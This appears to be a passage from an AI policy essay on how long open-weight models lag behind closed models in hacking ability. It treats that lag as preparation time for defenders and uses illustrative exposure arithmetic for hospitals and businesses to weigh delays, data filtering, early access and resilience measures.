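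Their contrast between software and society has weakened since 2020. AI can now turn a published fix into an attack within hours, while companies take weeks to install the fix. Unlike the problem of fake voices, software flaws can still be fixed completely, but "automatic" updates don't reach a hospital's old scanner or a factory's control system.

The same field also offers a more hopeful precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained the most because they had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that, for a period in the early internet, 15-year-olds could knock leading online shops offline. Zhang cites early polling of experts which suggests that AI may also favour attackers at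 first, so defenders could suffer badly even if they eventually come out ahead.

Some defenders already depend on open-weight models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

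Both have a point, because they are talking about different defenders. Hugging Face is a software company whose engineers can have a new model running the day it comes out, so it can change about as fast as its attackers. Most hospitals can't change that fast, but Delangue's argument would apply to them if companies like Hugging Face turned what they learned into products that hospitals could switch on. That may well happen, but it takes time, and how much time they have depends on the lag.

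### The lag as preparation time

While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, defenders know what is coming and most attackers can't use it yet. AISI describes this period as preparation time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called it an "adaptation buffer" and argued that governments should concentrate on using it well.

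Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Such controls get harder to maintain because the first model to reach a level of capability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then drops quickly. Regulators can track the few organisations with enormous computing clusters if the rules apply only to frontier models. Rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, have to cover more and more people, eventually including anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

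Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying open releases of a capability, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. Toner supports both, so the disagreement with the proposal is about permanent restrictions, not a delay of some months.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt to use the buffer. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations were meant to find and fix flaws in their software. They had 63 days before the general release of Claude Fable 5, and more than twice as long before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The median company took 43 days to fix a critical flaw in 2025, so 63 days was a useful head start, although those 43 days begin only after someone has found the flaw and, usually, after the software's maker has written a fix.

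Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices have little capacity to defend themselves. A hospital outside the programme benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and it installs the fixes.

An example shows how much depends on the slowest organisations. Let L be the lag in months between a closed model and the first open-weight model with the same hacking ability, and R the number of months an organisation needs to fix the weakness that this ability exposes. Its exposure, also in months, is:

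E = R − L, or zero if R is smaller than L

This example assumes that every organisation starts repairs on the day the closed model appears, that the closed model's safeguards hold, and that attackers use the open model as soon as it comes out. The lags below are the shortest and longest in AISI's range. The repair times are assumptions meant to represent a software company, an ordinary business and a hospital with old equipment.

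| Time needed for the repair | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
| 6 months | 2 months | none |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

The software company is safe whether the lag is four months or seven, and the hospital is at risk either way. The difference matters only for the ordinary business, which the longer lag protects completely.

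These assumptions mostly favour the defenders. If organisations start two months late, perhaps because they didn't hear about the closed model or didn't believe the reports, the software company is exposed for one month under the shorter lag and the hospital for ten. If criminals can already use the closed model through stolen keys and jailbreaks, the lag doesn't protect against them, and exposure lasts the full 3, 6 or 12 months. But attackers also need time to learn a new model, and if they take a month, every exposure in the table is a month shorter.

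The same arithmetic can compare a delay with faster repairs. Suppose that, of 100 organisations, 50 need three months to make repairs, 30 need six and 20 need twelve. With a four-month lag, they are exposed for a combined 220 months. Delaying the open model by two months reduces the total to 120. Keeping the original release date but helping the slowest 20 finish in six months reduces it to 100. Doing both reduces it to zero. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why supporters of delay and supporters of better defences needn't be rivals.

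### What could be done about each premise

Most proposals attack one or two of the premises, and each has a cost that its supporters tend to mention last.

| Measure | Premise it attacks | Main cost | Usual reply from supporters of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about methods | 1 | Outsiders can't check the work or build on it | Rivals will discover the method anyway |
| Delayed or staged release | 1 and 5 | Lawful users have to wait too | Someone else will release an equivalent |
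| Limits on distillation | 1 | Smaller developers lose a standard technique | Punish fraud, not the technique |
| Filtering of training data | 1 and 2 | The model loses some harmless knowledge | Users should decide what a model is for |
| Early access for defenders | 5 | The developer chooses whom to protect first | Open weights would help every defender |
| General resilience | 4 and 5 | Public money and years of coordination | This should be the main response |

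The argument about secrecy and delay goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was pointless, and proved that a capable outsider could build such a model. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Many people who would misuse a model could never build one. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account, a problem that grows as models become more powerful.

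Supporters of openness also think the benefits are large enough to outweigh a good deal of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues list several. With open weights, people outside a few companies can decide how a model should behave. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which is impossible once a company withdraws a closed one. Developers can adapt a model to languages that its makers neglected. Kapoor and colleagues also note reservations, such as that some research needs the training data too, which developers often don't release. The six steps for estimating marginal risk don't include a way to weigh that risk against these benefits, so two people can agree on the risk of a release and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

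Limits on distillation would lengthen the lag only if they worked. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that a ban is unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even a successful ban would slow Chinese developers without stopping them, and it would protect two or three leading American companies at the expense of all the others. Fedasiuk proposes sanctions against large-scale fraud instead. This much narrower measure may achieve only a few weeks' delay, which in the example would help some ordinary businesses but hardly any hospitals.

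Filtering training data is an unusual safeguard because it still has an effect after a model's weights are released, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the data. The two models differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, and half of a very large amount of biology data may be enough to learn from.

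Other studies have found that stricter filtering of training data greatly reduces what a model knows about dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues describe one method that needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering that strictly may make a model less useful to medical researchers. A model with a web browser can also look up some of the information that was filtered out.

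Early access places little burden on anyone except the developer, which loses sales while it waits. It also gives the developer a lot of power, because choosing who sees a dangerous model first means choosing whose systems will be safest when others get it. The developer has reasons to favour its customers. A government could choose instead, though it might favour its own agencies.

Resilience covers everything that reduces the damage once a capability has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation similarly, as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. The paper recommends adaptation partly because restrictions become harder to maintain as the number of developers grows, and partly because they block good uses along with bad ones. Toner's examples of resilience include training the operators of critical infrastructure,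 planning for recovery from major cyberattacks and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. Companies that make DNA to order could also screen their orders. That would weaken the fourth premise, because someone with perfect instructions would still lack the materials.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this approach to strict controls, which in their view gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open weights and even access to closed services, and they would face the same demand again with the next technology. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit strong encryption because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

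The two also explain why resilience is neglected. A president can restrict a handful of companies by order, but protecting thousands of schools and hospitals takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, at which the American government has a poor record. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they stress that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. However, this means that taxpayers and the organisations under attack would mostly pay for it, rather than the companies whose models created the need.

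Rapid progress is the greatest threat to this approach, and Toner is not confident that it would work if several new dangers arrived within a few years. Suppose closed models make a large jump in hacking ability every six months, and each jump exposes a new weakness that takes the hospital a year to repair, though it can work on several repairs at once. If open models lag by four months, the hospital is exposed continuously from the fourth month onwards, because open models catch up with each jump before the hospital has repaired the previous weakness. If they lag by seven months, it is exposed for five months out of every six. The hospital would be safe only if the lag grew to a full year or its repairs became much faster.
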